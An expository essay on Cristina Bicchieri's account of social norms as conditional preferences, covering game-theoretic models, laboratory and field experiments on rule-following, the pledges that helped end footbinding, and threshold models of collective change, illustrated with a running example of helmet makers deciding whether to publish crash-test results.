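# Conditional preferences and how competing actors adopt norms together

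## What is a norm that depends on what others do?

A social norm is a group's informal rule, such as waiting your turn in a queue, returning a favour or leaving a tip. No court enforces it, and people often gain by breaking it. In an influential account, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm because they believe that others follow it and that others think they should too. Without those beliefs, they would prefer to do something else.

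An imaginary bicycle helmet company has years of crash-test results and would publish them if the other helmet makers published theirs. Publishing alone seems foolish to its managers, because buyers would see all of its weak scores and none of its competitors'. So the company keeps its results private, even though its managers may well think publication is a good thing. Every one of its competitors may have similar results and be thinking the same.

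### Preferences, expectations and games

Bicchieri uses *preference* to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, all things considered, which can differ from liking it more. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the first chapter of *Norms in the Wild*, Bicchieri (2017) gives the example of someone who likes chocolate ice cream more than vanilla but prefers vanilla because she is allergic to chocolate. A preference is *conditional* when it holds only if the person has certain beliefs about what others do or think should be done. The helmet company's preference for publishing is conditional.

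Those beliefs are *expectations*, and they come in two types. An *empirical expectation* is a belief about what other people do or will do. A visitor to England who has always seen cars on the left expects to see them there next time. A *normative expectation* is a belief about what other people think one should do, which can differ from one's own opinion. A mother may see nothing wrong with nursing a newborn and still be sure that the women of her village think a good mother waits to nurse.

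*Diagnosing Norms* reprints survey figures that show how far opinion and conduct can differ. In Burkina Faso in 2006, 72.5 per cent of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone female genital cutting, while support for it was 11.1 per cent. The gap suggests that something other than approval kept the practice going. It does not show what, because the interviewers asked women about their attitudes and not their expectations. The women may have feared their neighbours' reaction, misjudged their neighbours' views, or never considered an alternative.

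Bicchieri calls the people whose conduct or approval matters to a given decision the *reference network*, and they need not live nearby. She mentions a Pakistani man who had lived in Milan for twenty years and killed his daughter over a code of honour. The people who mattered to him were relatives and friends in his home village, not his Italian neighbours and colleagues. For the helmet company, the network is probably the other helmet makers and perhaps a few large retailers.

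The rest of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no party can do better by changing its own choice alone. A *coordination game* has several equilibria, and each party wants above all to match the others. In Bicchieri's example, two people want to spend their time together, but one prefers golf and the other opera. Each gets 2 if they go together to his or her own favourite, 1 if they go together to the other's, and 0 if they go separately. Going to golf together and going to the opera together are both equilibria, and which one comes about depends on where each expects the other to go.

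In a *mixed-motive game*, the parties can all gain by cooperating, but each is tempted not to. Suppose buyers would trust helmets more, and buy more of them, if all makers published their results. A maker that kept quiet while its competitors published might do even better, since it would benefit from the trust while hiding its own weak scores.

### The definition of 2006

Bicchieri gave her fullest definition in *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*. It concerns a rule, a type of situation that one can model as a mixed-motive game, and a population. The rule is a social norm in that population if a large enough part of the population meets two conditions, the second of which has conditions of its own:

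1. *Contingency.* The person knows that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of this type.
2. *Conditional preference.* The person prefers to follow the rule in such situations, provided that she believes
   - (a) that enough others in the population follow it (empirical expectations), and
   - (b) that enough others expect her to follow it (normative expectations), or, in a stronger variant, that they expect it, want it and may reward or punish her (normative expectations with sanctions).

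The contingency condition exists because norms apply to particular kinds of situation. A norm of revenge may not apply when the death was an accident, and few people feel obliged to return a favour that was really a bribe. People can therefore try to avoid a norm by arguing about which kind of situation they are in, or by staying out of such situations altogether.

People usually base their empirical expectations on what they have seen others do. When the conduct is private, they rely on its visible consequences, which can mislead them. Bicchieri's example is a norm against sex before marriage. If couples use contraception, there are few pregnancies, and everyone may go on believing that the norm is widely followed long after that has stopped being true.

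The two variants of (b) reflect a difference between people. Some conform simply because they consider what others expect of them legitimate. Others conform only if a sanction is possible, because they fear blame or hope to please, and these motives stop working when nobody can observe the act. *The Rules We Live By* therefore concludes that a norm can survive anonymity only if a critical number of people accept the expectations as reasonable.

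The definition needs a separate clause about preference because a person can hold all the relevant beliefs and still not want to comply. Someone dividing a cake may know the rule of equal shares, expect others to keep it, know that they expect the same of her, and still cut herself the larger piece. She is a candidate for following the norm if she prefers the equal cut when she holds these beliefs but would not prefer it without them.

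How many others count as "enough" varies from person to person. Each person has a *threshold*, the share of others who must follow the rule before she will. To conform, she only has to believe that her threshold has been reached, even if she doesn't know how many people actually follow the norm.

### What changed by 2017

*Norms in the Wild* grew out of work with UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, and Bicchieri wrote it largely for people who run programmes in the field, so the definition in *Diagnosing Norms* is shorter. A social norm is a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe that most members of their reference network follow it and that most think one ought to.

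The short definition replaces the population with a reference network and "enough" with "most", and it leaves sanctions to the commentary. It also drops the mixed-motive game, which makes it wider. That suits some of the book's own cases. Child marriage, as Bicchieri remarks, does not seem to protect the wider society from any particular harm, yet families who depart from it still meet blame and gossip. However, Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, restate the longer version's contingency condition and again place social norms in mixed-motive games, so the short definition looks more like a working tool than a change of mind.

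The most important change for the theory is in the second expectation. The philosopher Francesco Guala's *Review of Cristina Bicchieri's Norms in the wild* (2017) compares her definitions of 1993, 2006 and 2017. The 1993 definition required only that people prefer to conform if almost everyone else does, and believe that almost everyone does. It did not use the word "ought". The 2006 definition added that others "expect" conformity, which the accompanying text allowed to be read in two ways. Competitors might predict that the helmet company will publish because it always has, or they might think it has an obligation to. If it stopped publishing, the first group would be surprised and the second indignant. The 2017 definition keeps only the reading in which others think there is an obligation to conform.

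Guala describes this as a move from a reductive account of norms to a non-reductive one. The early definition explained norms entirely through plain facts about preferences and predictions, while the later ones include an unexplained "ought". He does not think this makes them circular, since they explain a group's norm through the normative beliefs of individuals. But he asks what a normative belief is. He suggests it might be a prediction plus a readiness to punish, or a bundle of reactions such as reproach and annoyance. He also asks why the mere fact that someone thinks I ought to do something should move me to do it.

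The earlier book answers that last question with three motives: fear, the wish to please, and the acceptance of an expectation as legitimate. Only the third is puzzling, and the book doesn't fully explain it, because "legitimate" is itself a normative word. In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless objects more generally to theories, such as Bicchieri's, that start with individuals' attitudes and preferences and define norms in terms of them. Whatever its philosophical merits, starting there has a practical advantage for studying how norms change, because researchers can ask people what they believe about others, change those beliefs and see whether their conduct changes.

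### Norms that nobody follows

In Bicchieri's account, *conditional followers* know a rule and would prefer to follow it if they had the right expectations about others. *Actual followers* are the conditional followers who have those expectations and therefore prefer to follow the rule. A rule is a social norm if there are enough conditional followers, and the population follows it if there are also enough actual followers.

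A norm can therefore exist while nobody obeys it. For example, ten helmet makers might all know what it would mean to publish crash tests, and all be willing to do so if they thought that most of the others did and that the trade regarded it as a duty. If none of them thinks so, all ten are conditional followers but none publishes. By the definition, a norm of publication already exists among them, though this is an odd way of speaking and one could as well call it a potential norm. The definition is useful because it identifies why none of them publishes. They lack the right beliefs about one another, so nobody has to persuade them that publication is good or pay them to do it.

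A norm can also exist without visible obedience when people avoid the situations in which they would have to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's description of the Ik, hunter-gatherers close to starvation who hunted alone and in secret to avoid meeting anyone they would have to share with. *The Rules We Live By* adds that they mended leaking roofs at night to escape offers of help that they would have to repay. The secret hunting makes sense only if the Ik had a norm of sharing, though an observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few and might have concluded that no such norm existed.

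### Habits, fashions, conventions and moral rules

Companies that all publish their test results look the same from outside, whatever their reasons for publishing. To find those reasons, we can ask what each company would do if the others stopped publishing, or if the others no longer cared.

People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect others to do the same, but they would wear coats even if others stopped. Bicchieri calls this kind of shared habit a *custom*, which people prefer unconditionally because it meets a need. If every helmet maker published its results to get an insurer's discount, publication would be a custom.

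*Moral rules* are also unconditional, at least in principle. A person who thinks killing is wrong will not start killing because her neighbours do. For Bicchieri, the same rule can be moral for one person and social for another, and she suggests telling which it is by looking at how people excuse breaking it. Someone who defends an unfair division by saying that others are unfair too shows that her own fairness depended on theirs. Bicchieri also concedes that extreme circumstances can weaken even a commitment against killing, so "unconditional" describes a person's reasons under normal circumstances and does not guarantee how that person will act.

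Fashions depend on what people expect others to do. A woman who buys very high heels because the fashionable people in her town wear them would stop if they did. Bicchieri calls this kind of pattern a *descriptive norm*, one that people prefer to follow only because of their empirical expectations. (Psychologists often use the term for anything that most people do, which would include the coats.) The dependence can be one-way, since the women she copies may not know that she exists. Nobody will reproach her for wearing flat shoes.

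A *convention*, such as driving on the right, is a descriptive norm in which each person wants to match the others and they want her to match them. Self-interest sustains an established convention, because a driver who departs from it puts herself in danger. For the same reason, a convention exists only while people follow it, whereas a social norm can exist even when people aren't following it.

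Empirical expectations are not enough to sustain a social norm. If I expect my neighbours to return favours, that alone gives me a reason to accept theirs and return none. On this account, a person repays a favour she could safely forget because she also believes that others think she should. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman cleans her teeth whatever her colleagues do, but she would not ask for pay in proportion to her education if she expected them to ask for pay based on seniority.

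Bicchieri acknowledges that the borders between these categories are blurred. A trader on an exchange floor who invents her own hand signals only loses a sale, but a driver who ignores the traffic rules endangers other people. They blame him for it, so the convention has acquired the "ought" of a social norm. A behavior that is only a shared pattern in one group can also be a norm in another. Casual dress on Fridays is optional in an office, but wearing the wrong clothes in a street gang can bring punishment.

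### How a norm changes the prisoner's dilemma

The *prisoner's dilemma* is the standard example of a mixed-motive game. Suppose two helmet makers each decide once whether to publish their results (cooperate) or withhold them (defect). In the version Bicchieri uses, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 4.

A company that cares only about these sums will defect. Withholding brings it 4 instead of 3 if its competitor publishes, and 1 instead of 0 if its competitor withholds. The same reasoning holds for the competitor, so both withhold and each gets 1, although each could have had 3 if both had published. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium.

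Someone who follows a norm of cooperation, and whose expectations are in place, ranks the four outcomes differently. The appendix to *The Rules We Live By* gives a formula for this. When one party breaks the norm, the formula takes the player's own payoff and subtracts the victim's loss multiplied by *k*, the player's sensitivity to the norm. The deduction applies whether the player is the offender or the victim. Here a lone defection reduces the victim's payoff from 3 to 0, so the deduction is 3*k*. There is no deduction when both defect, because the norm requires cooperation only towards those who cooperate. The last column of the table uses *k* = 2.

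| Outcome for one player | Payoff | Rank if self-interested | Rank if a norm follower | Value to a norm follower (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | second | best | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | third | second | 1 |
| Defects alone | 4 | best | third | −2 |
| Cooperates alone | 0 | worst | worst | −6 |

If both players are norm followers, the game is no longer a dilemma. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. If the other defects, a player gets 1 for defecting and −6 for cooperating. Each player's best reply is to do what the other does, so this is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Both players do better under mutual cooperation, but they will both defect if each expects the other to.

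The sensitivity need not be great. With these payoffs mutual cooperation becomes stable once *k* exceeds one third, and the full ranking in the table appears once it exceeds 1. (Bicchieri's appendix sets the payoff for joint cooperation at 2, and there *k* must exceed 1 for cooperation to be stable at all.)

However, a player rarely knows whom she is facing. Suppose the other company is either a norm follower that will publish or a purely self-interested company that will not, and let *p* be the probability that it is a norm follower. The expected payoff is then 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) from publishing and −2*p* + (1 − *p*) from withholding. These are equal at *p* = 7/12, so our company should publish if it thinks its competitor is more than about 58 per cent likely to do so. A company more sensitive to the norm would publish at a lower probability, though never below one half with these payoffs.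 The appendix gives one half as the threshold for its own example, but this seems to be a slip, since the payoffs printed there give five sevenths. In either example, the empirical expectation is now a probability, and the company withholds if it falls below the threshold, even though its preferences and its sensitivity to the norm are unchanged.

The number of people cooperating can also fall. A norm follower who sees the other player defect revises her estimate of that player and may go back to defecting, as she would in the ordinary dilemma. Repeated laboratory games show this shift from early cooperation to defection.

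The model helps answer Guala's objection that it is odd to make a preference depend on a belief. In his view, John cares about what Jane will do, and his belief about her should affect his decision but not what he wants. The formula fits this view because the value of each outcome is fixed and beliefs enter only through *p*. However, it has no term for normative expectations, and using it requires assuming that they are met. A later model that Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe partly fixes this by making beliefs part of the player's motivation. Its term for the norm drops out when a player does not believe that the others will follow any rule.

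Kind people and norm followers may both cooperate, but the idea of a norm isn't redundant, because the two differ over outcomes in which only one player cooperates. A benevolent player would rather cooperate alone than cheat alone, while a norm follower may prefer the reverse. Bicchieri proposes an experiment to separate them, in which people are told that the other player will move second and must do the opposite of what they do. They can then only cooperate alone or cheat alone. If cooperating alone means a moderate loss, benevolent people should still choose it, but someone who cooperates only because of the norm has no reason to.

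### Does anyone actually think like this?

Bicchieri offers the definition as a *rational reconstruction*, a precise concept that replaces a vague one and yields predictions that experimenters can test. She does not claim that people in a queue compute probabilities about the person behind them, and few do. In her view, people follow norms automatically much of the time, in response to cues from the situation. The beliefs and preferences are dispositions that become apparent when something disturbs them. For example, a man who tells the truth without thinking about it may not discover that his honesty was conditional until somebody asks him what he would do in a world of liars.

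Guala thinks this concedes more than she admits. In a waiting room with a no-smoking sign, people leave their cigarettes in their pockets because of the sign. When a woman lights up, they start to wonder what the others expect. On his reading, people follow the norm out of habit on ordinary days, and expectations take over when someone breaks the norm or tries to change it, so her definition covers only half of the psychology. He allows that her definition may still explain why people return to the norm after a disturbance.

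That half is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to publish its test results. According to *The Rules We Live By*, people are more likely to deliberate when they have to answer for the choice, when its consequences are large and lasting, and when they have time to think. A board that debates whether to publish meets all three conditions. The theory is still awkward to apply to companies, because Bicchieri's conditional followers are individual people. Saying that a company "expects" its competitors to publish treats its managers, engineers and lawyers as if they shared one set of beliefs and one threshold.

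## Do people follow norms only when others do?

Researchers can test Bicchieri's account by changing what individuals believe about others and seeing whether they then act differently. Asking people about their beliefs and comparing the answers with their conduct is easier, but it can't show that the beliefs caused the conduct. If the managers who publish test results are also the ones who expect their competitors to publish, that fits the theory, but they may publish for reasons of their own and assume that other companies are like theirs. They may also have adopted whichever belief suited the decision they wanted to make.

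People can bend their beliefs about what others do to suit their own interests. Bicchieri and Dimant (2019), in *Nudging with Care*, report an experiment in which participants rolled a die in private and could gain by lying about the result. Before rolling, they were asked whether most people in an earlier group had lied. Among those who did not yet know they would get the chance to lie, 47.2 per cent thought most had, compared with 62.8 per cent of those who knew. A researcher who only compared beliefs with conduct might well have found that liars expect others to lie, and concluded that the belief caused the lying.

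### How to test for a conditional preference

Andrighetto and Vriens (2022) write in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* that most research on social norms takes their effect for granted, and they describe a stricter procedure. Researchers first ask people what they think one should do in a situation, what they expect others to do, and what they expect others to think one should do. Researchers can pay people for correctly guessing others' answers to encourage accuracy.

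Measuring people's expectations can show that they share the ones a norm requires, but not that they act on them. To test that, researchers change the expectations, for example by telling people how others behaved or by varying the details of an imaginary situation. If people's behavior changes too, it depended on the expectations. If they do the same thing whatever they learn about others, their preference is unconditional.

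### When people do one thing and approve of another

People usually do what they approve of, so it is hard to tell whether others respond to the behavior or the approval. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, separated the two with a dictator game, in which one person (the "dictator") divides money between herself and someone who has no say. They shifted dictators' expectations about what others do and what others approve of toward either fairness or selfishness. Sometimes these expectations conflicted, as when a dictator believed that most dictators are selfish but that most people think one should be fair.

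In these cases, the dictators' choices followed what they expected other dictators to do. Once Bicchieri and Xiao accounted for those expectations, the dictators' beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect.

The result fits Bicchieri's definition, which requires both expectations. Bicchieri and Dimant add two explanations. People who see many others misbehave stop taking the threat of disapproval seriously, and people in general learn more from conduct than from opinion. Someone who hears that most people do not lie will usually infer that most disapprove of lying, but someone who hears that most people disapprove of lying is less likely to infer that most are honest.

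An appeal to do the right thing can suggest that few people do it. Bicchieri and Dimant mention surveys in which 25 per cent of Indian teachers were absent from school on a given day. They suspect that telling teachers to improve their attendance would make absence seem normal, and that it would be better to tell them that three quarters of their colleagues turn up.

However, the dictator game may understate the importance of approval. The recipient cannot respond, so the dictator has little reason to fear sanctions, which is one of Bicchieri's motives for meeting normative expectations. Approval also seems to have offset the influence of what others did in a field experiment by Schultz and colleagues that Bicchieri and Dimant describe. Homeowners learned how their electricity use compared with that of others in the area. Those who used more than average cut back, and those who used less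 began to use more. When the researchers added a smiling face for low use and a frowning one for high use, the heavy users still cut back, but the light users did not increase their use. Approval may have been enough to keep the light users from following others because saving electricity also saved them money, whereas a fair dictator has to give money away.

People can also explain away what they learn about others' conduct, as Bicchieri and Dimant found in a trust game. In this game an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to return. Some trustees learned that most trustees in an earlier survey had returned at least half, and some faced a small fine for returning less. Returning half was expensive for trustees who had received the investor's whole endowment, and these trustees returned less when they got both the information and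 the fine. Bicchieri and Dimant think they told themselves that returning half had been cheap for the majority. A helmet maker with poor scores could similarly say that the competitors that had already published theirs had little to lose. Trustees who instead learned what most people thought one should return did not have this excuse, since few would claim that only some people have a duty to reciprocate.

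People also make little effort to find out what others do. In *Words or deeds?* (Xiao and Bicchieri 2012), most dictators looked at free information before they decided, and they were as likely to choose information about what others approved of as about what others did. But more than 80 per cent would not pay even a very small sum for it. Someone with a conditional preference may therefore act on an old or mistaken belief about others because she never checks it.

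### Half of people cooperate if others do

*Public goods games*, which are prisoner's dilemmas with more players and more choices, measure conditionality more exactly. In a typical version, four people each have 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each token she puts in, while the group gains 0.6 overall. Each person ends up with 32 tokens if all four put in everything, and with 20 if nobody puts in anything.

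Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had people play a game of this type once. They used a variant of the *strategy method*, in which participants state in advance how they would respond to each thing the others might do. Researchers can then see how a person's contribution depends on the others' without guessing what she believed. About a third of the participants were free riders, who would contribute nothing regardless of what the others did. Half were *conditional cooperators*, who would contribute more if the others contributed more. Other early laboratory experiments also put the share of conditional cooperators at roughly half.

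These shares help explain why people who play such games repeatedly tend to cooperate at first and then stop. Suppose that three members of a group of four always match the group's average contribution in the previous round, while the fourth never contributes. If the three each begin by giving all 20 of their tokens, the average is 15. They each give 15 in the second round, about 11 in the third and less than 2 in the tenth. The three are as willing to cooperate as they were at the start, but they give less because they have learned to expect less from the group.

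The experiment tests only how people respond to what others do. A conditional cooperator might believe she has a duty to contribute when others do, which would make her a follower of a social norm. She might equally just dislike being taken advantage of. Fischbacher and colleagues show that many people's cooperation is conditional, as Bicchieri's theory requires, but they do not show that it depends on beliefs about what others think is right.

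### Obeying a rule for no apparent reason

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tested both expectations with a rule that people have almost no reason to obey. In experiments with about 14,000 participants, nearly all of them online, each person had to move a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finish line. Participants started with 20 money units, worth one dollar, and lost one unit every second. The experimenters told them that the rule was to wait for the green light, which came after 12 seconds, but also that they would earn the most by moving as fast as possible. Each participant acted alone and anonymously, and breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty.

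Even so, 65.6 per cent waited, and waiting cost them about half of what they could have earned. The share was 70 per cent among participants who went straight to the task and 57.8 per cent among those who first had to answer questions about how much each choice would earn them. Some people therefore seem to wait by default, but not once they have thought about what it costs them, which supports Guala's view that people ordinarily follow norms out of habit. The result does not depend on traffic lights, since 59.7 per cent obeyed when the rule was instead to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared.

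Participants could still have had expectations about others, and Gächter and colleagues found that they did. Of the new participants they asked to judge the task as onlookers, 90 per cent thought most people would consider breaking the rule inappropriate, and the median guess was that 60 per cent would obey it. They then used the strategy method to test whether such expectations affected decisions. Some participants decided whether they would wait in each of five scenarios, in which the share of others who disapproved of breaking the rule ranged from under 20 per cent to over 80 per cent. Others made the same decision for scenarios that varied the share of people who obeyed the rule.

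| Participant's choices across the five scenarios | Scenarios about others' disapproval | Scenarios about others' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 19% | 20% |
| Never obeys | 29% | 34% |
| Obeys once enough others disapprove or obey | 30% | 31% |
| No steady pattern | 22% | 15% |

Average obedience rose from 35 to 56 per cent between the lowest and highest levels of disapproval, and from 28.5 to 56 per cent between the lowest and highest levels of obedience by others. So the people Bicchieri describes exist, and the experiment shows their thresholds. But they were only about three in ten participants, and about two in ten obeyed regardless.

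The second figure may overestimate how many people obey regardless of what they expect others to do or think. Each participant saw scenarios about either disapproval or conduct, not both. Someone who obeyed even when hardly anyone disapproved of breaking the rule may have assumed that most people still obeyed it. To find out who obeys without either expectation, researchers would have to use scenarios in which few people obey the rule and few disapprove of breaking it.

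In another experiment, participants did the task a second time, and most could now see how one to six earlier participants had behaved. Of those who saw nobody, 77 per cent waited. Seeing only people who waited made little difference. One rule-breaker in a group of two or more reduced obedience by about eight percentage points, and when all six people they saw broke the rule, 55 per cent of participants still waited. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, likewise found that examples of rule-breaking lead to more of it. Gächter and colleagues also report that participants who had watched others break the rule considered breaking it less inappropriate, but their opinion of obeying it did not change.

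The last set of experiments added other reasons to obey the rule. In these experiments, 55 per cent of participants waited in the original task. When breaking the rule also cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, 61 per cent waited. Adding a 10 per cent chance of losing all one's earnings for breaking the rule made almost no difference, but a 90 per cent chance raised the figure to 78 per cent. Expectations had effects about as large as that of the 90 per cent chance. In the baseline task, averaged over two rounds of experiments, going from the lowest to the highest level added 20 percentage points for expected disapproval and 23 for expected obedience.

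These findings warrant some caution because almost all the participants were American online workers, the researchers did not preregister their plans, and an experimenter had announced the rule. People doing a paid task may feel they should do what the person paying them asks. Gächter and colleagues reply that rules are by nature demands, so obedience to the experimenter is what they wanted to study. This reply is reasonable for laws and company policies, but less convincing for social norms, which usually have no author whom people might want to please.

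### Do people follow norms for their own sake?

The participants who always waited are hard to explain if norms work only through expectations. In *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology* (2018), the philosophers Daniel Kelly and Taylor Davis consider Bicchieri's account too narrow because they think people also follow norms for the norms' own sake. Someone who has thoroughly absorbed the rule of queuing may wait her turn without thinking about what others do or would say.

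Bicchieri could reply that such a person is following a moral or personal rule, which her definition of a social norm deliberately excludes. The same rule can be a social norm for someone else, as Bicchieri and Dimant illustrate with the veil. Many Muslim women wear it proudly as a sign of their religious identity, while others, in strict countries, may wear it only to avoid severe penalties. This distinction matters in practice. If a family marries off its daughters early because it thinks this is right, hearing that the neighbours have stopped will not change its mind.

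The reply preserves the definition, but it also makes it true by definition that people follow social norms only when they expect others to. No experiment could then count against the claim, though experimenters could still ask how many people treat a given rule as a social norm and how many obey it regardless. The rule to wait in a grey area until a cross disappears is also hard to call moral, since following it benefits nobody. The people who always wait may believe in general that one should do as one is asked, or they may simply respect rules as such. If they respect rules as such, Kelly and Davis are right that Bicchieri's categories do not describe this motive well.

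People who follow a norm regardless of what others do matter to how norms change, because they can move first. If nine of the ten helmet makers would publish their test results once another did, a single maker that publishes regardless gives them the evidence they need. According to Andrighetto and Vriens, the first people to depart from an old norm do so because of their own beliefs about what is right, and most of the rest follow later because their expectations have changed, even if their own opinions have not.

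If one person in five follows a rule unconditionally, as in the traffic-light task, a random group of ten people has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one, and a group of four has a 59 per cent chance. These figures are probably too optimistic for companies, because the participants who waited for the green light gave up about half a dollar, while a helmet maker that published alone could lose a good part of its sales.

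## Must everyone change at the same time?

A helmet maker that publishes its test results whatever its competitors do makes it possible for them to follow one at a time. Yet people often describe the end of a norm as something that a group must do together. They could mean any of four things:

1. Nobody gains by leaving the norm alone.
2. Expectations have to change across the group.
3. The members have to switch at the same moment.
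4. Every member has to switch.

Under most established norms, few people gain by abandoning the norm alone, and it will not end until expectations change across the group. This *collective change* can take years and may not include everyone. It need not be a *simultaneous change*, in which several people switch at the same moment and none goes first.

### Why nobody wants to go first

Traffic offers the best case for simultaneous change. In 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, explains why the Swedes could not have switched one by one. The rest of continental Europe drove on the right, and drivers who crossed the border caused accidents by using the wrong lane, so Sweden stood to gain from the change. But even if every Swede had believed this, anyone who began driving on the right alone would soon have died.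 In Pakistan, where people drive on the left, a local religious party once told the pious to drive on the right. It withdrew the instruction within two weeks, after several serious accidents.

All four claims are true of the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Everyone is worse off when some drivers keep left and others keep right than when all drivers keep to the same side, and drivers cannot choose whom they meet, so they all have to switch at once. With most norms, adopting first is less risky. A helmet maker that publishes alone may lose sales, but it can survive for a while, and its competitors can watch what happens.

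Still, people may be unwilling to go first even when they risk much less than their lives. Mackie cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students in which 60 per cent of the women thought that people should abandon female genital cutting, but 66 per cent planned it for their own daughters. So at least 26 per cent of the women both opposed the practice and intended to continue it. Mackie attributes this to the marriage market. A mother who thinks that cutting is harmful may still have it done if she believes that her daughter could not otherwise marry.

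### How many have to move?

Suppose nine helmet makers all use an old crash test, although a better one exists. Buyers want to compare helmets, so a test is worth more to a maker if more of its competitors use it too. The old test's value to a maker is 3 multiplied by the share of its competitors that use it, and the new test's value is 5 multiplied by the share that use the new one. Each maker gets 3 now and would get 5 if they all switched, but a maker that switched alone would get nothing.

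Let *x* be the share of a maker's competitors that have switched. The new test is then worth 5*x* to the maker, and the old one is worth 3(1 − *x*). The new test is worth more when 5*x* > 3 − 3*x*, that is, when *x* > 3/8. Each maker has eight competitors, so it gains by switching once at least four of them have.

| Competitors that have switched | Old test pays | New test pays | Gain from switching |
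|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | 2.625 | 0.625 | −2 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.25 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.125 | 3.125 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

No maker will move first. But if five switch together, none of them has a reason to go back, because each has four competitors on the new test and gets 2.5, compared with 1.5 for returning to the old one. The other four makers now have five competitors on the new test. They get 3.125 if they follow and 1.125 if they don't, so they follow, and all nine end up with 5. The five are a *critical mass*, a group large enough for the rest to follow without further pressure. (Four is a borderline case. The other five makers would gain by following, but until they did, each of the four would do just as well by going back.)

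The five makers lose at first, since each had 3 under the old test and gets only 2.5 until the others follow. They must either trust the others to follow or be able to wait. Six makers could switch without that trust, because each would get 3.125 at once.

The five do not have to switch on the same day. Suppose that one maker switches each month for four months, and that the other five, who now gain by following, switch in the fifth. The first maker to switch earns 8.25 less over the first four months than if nobody had switched. After that it earns 2 more each month than it originally did, so it recovers its losses in a little over four more months. A patient maker that is sure others will follow can therefore profit by going first. However, going later costs less, so each maker would rather another went first. A simultaneous switch removes this problem, so it is useful even when it isn't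 necessary.

The same arithmetic can describe a social norm, since norm followers in a prisoner's dilemma also do best by matching one another.

### The pledges against footbinding

For about a thousand years, Chinese families bent and bandaged the feet of girls from about age six to make them small. The girls suffered severe pain, and perhaps one in ten died. Families who considered the custom useless kept it up because a daughter with natural feet could not make a proper marriage. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish it in 1665 with harsh penalties but failed.

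In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons made the promise about daughters affordable, since it gave the girls a supply of possible husbands. Larger societies adopted the pledge, and one founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share with bound feet was 99 per cent in 1889, 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. (These figures presumably refer to girls growing up at the time, because binding deformed the feet for life.)

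Mackie distinguishes the number of families that must abandon footbinding together to be better off from the number that must abandon it before everyone else follows. The second number was smaller for the nine helmet makers, but it is larger in Mackie's diagram because he assumes that binding gives a girl a greater advantage when fewer other girls have bound feet. A small association can then benefit its own members without persuading anyone outside it. To end the custom, it has to recruit more families or convince people that natural feet are better and binding worse than they had thought. Convincing them reduces the number of families needed to make the rest follow, so the existing association may already be large enough.

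Mackie compares footbinding to an audience in which everyone stands because the people in front are standing. Nobody can sit down alone without losing sight of the stage. If a whole column of people sits down, they get a poor view but can rest their legs, and they have a reason to persuade the next column to join them. Mackie writes that people will sit "only if enough others make the change at the same time", but "enough" need not mean everyone. The families in an anti-footbinding association committed themselves together, while the associations grew over decades and other families followed later. In the summer of 1998, Mackie learned that villages in Senegal had devised a similar pledge against genital cutting without knowing of his work. Malicounda's pledge had succeeded, and nearby villages made their own after deliberating.

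It is less certain that the pledges ended footbinding. Mackie reports an objection by Hill Gates, who surveyed Chinese women and found that almost none remembered hearing propaganda against the custom. Gates argues that it declined because cheap factory goods replaced the textiles that women with bound feet had made at home. Mackie replies that the reformers may have influenced rural families indirectly, and that footbinding disappeared for good while other customs concerning women changed unevenly. He adds that it ended in the cities between about 1895 and 1912, well before most changes in urban family life. The speed of the change does not show which explanation is right, because families who all lost the same source of income might have stopped at about the same time without any pledge.

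### When people have different thresholds

The nine helmet makers were identical, so if one was unwilling to go first, all were. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, asks what happens when people differ. He observes that game theory usually assumes everyone decides at the same time, and that it is poorly suited to large groups of people who want different things. An earlier analysis of riots assumed simultaneous decisions and concluded that a riot was likely to start only once enough members of a crowd had reached the same assessment. Simultaneous change can therefore seem necessary partly because of how people have modelled the problem.

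In Granovetter's example, 100 people stand in a square where a riot might break out. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. No two people had to act at the same moment, even though 99 of them would never have gone first.

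If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins him because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

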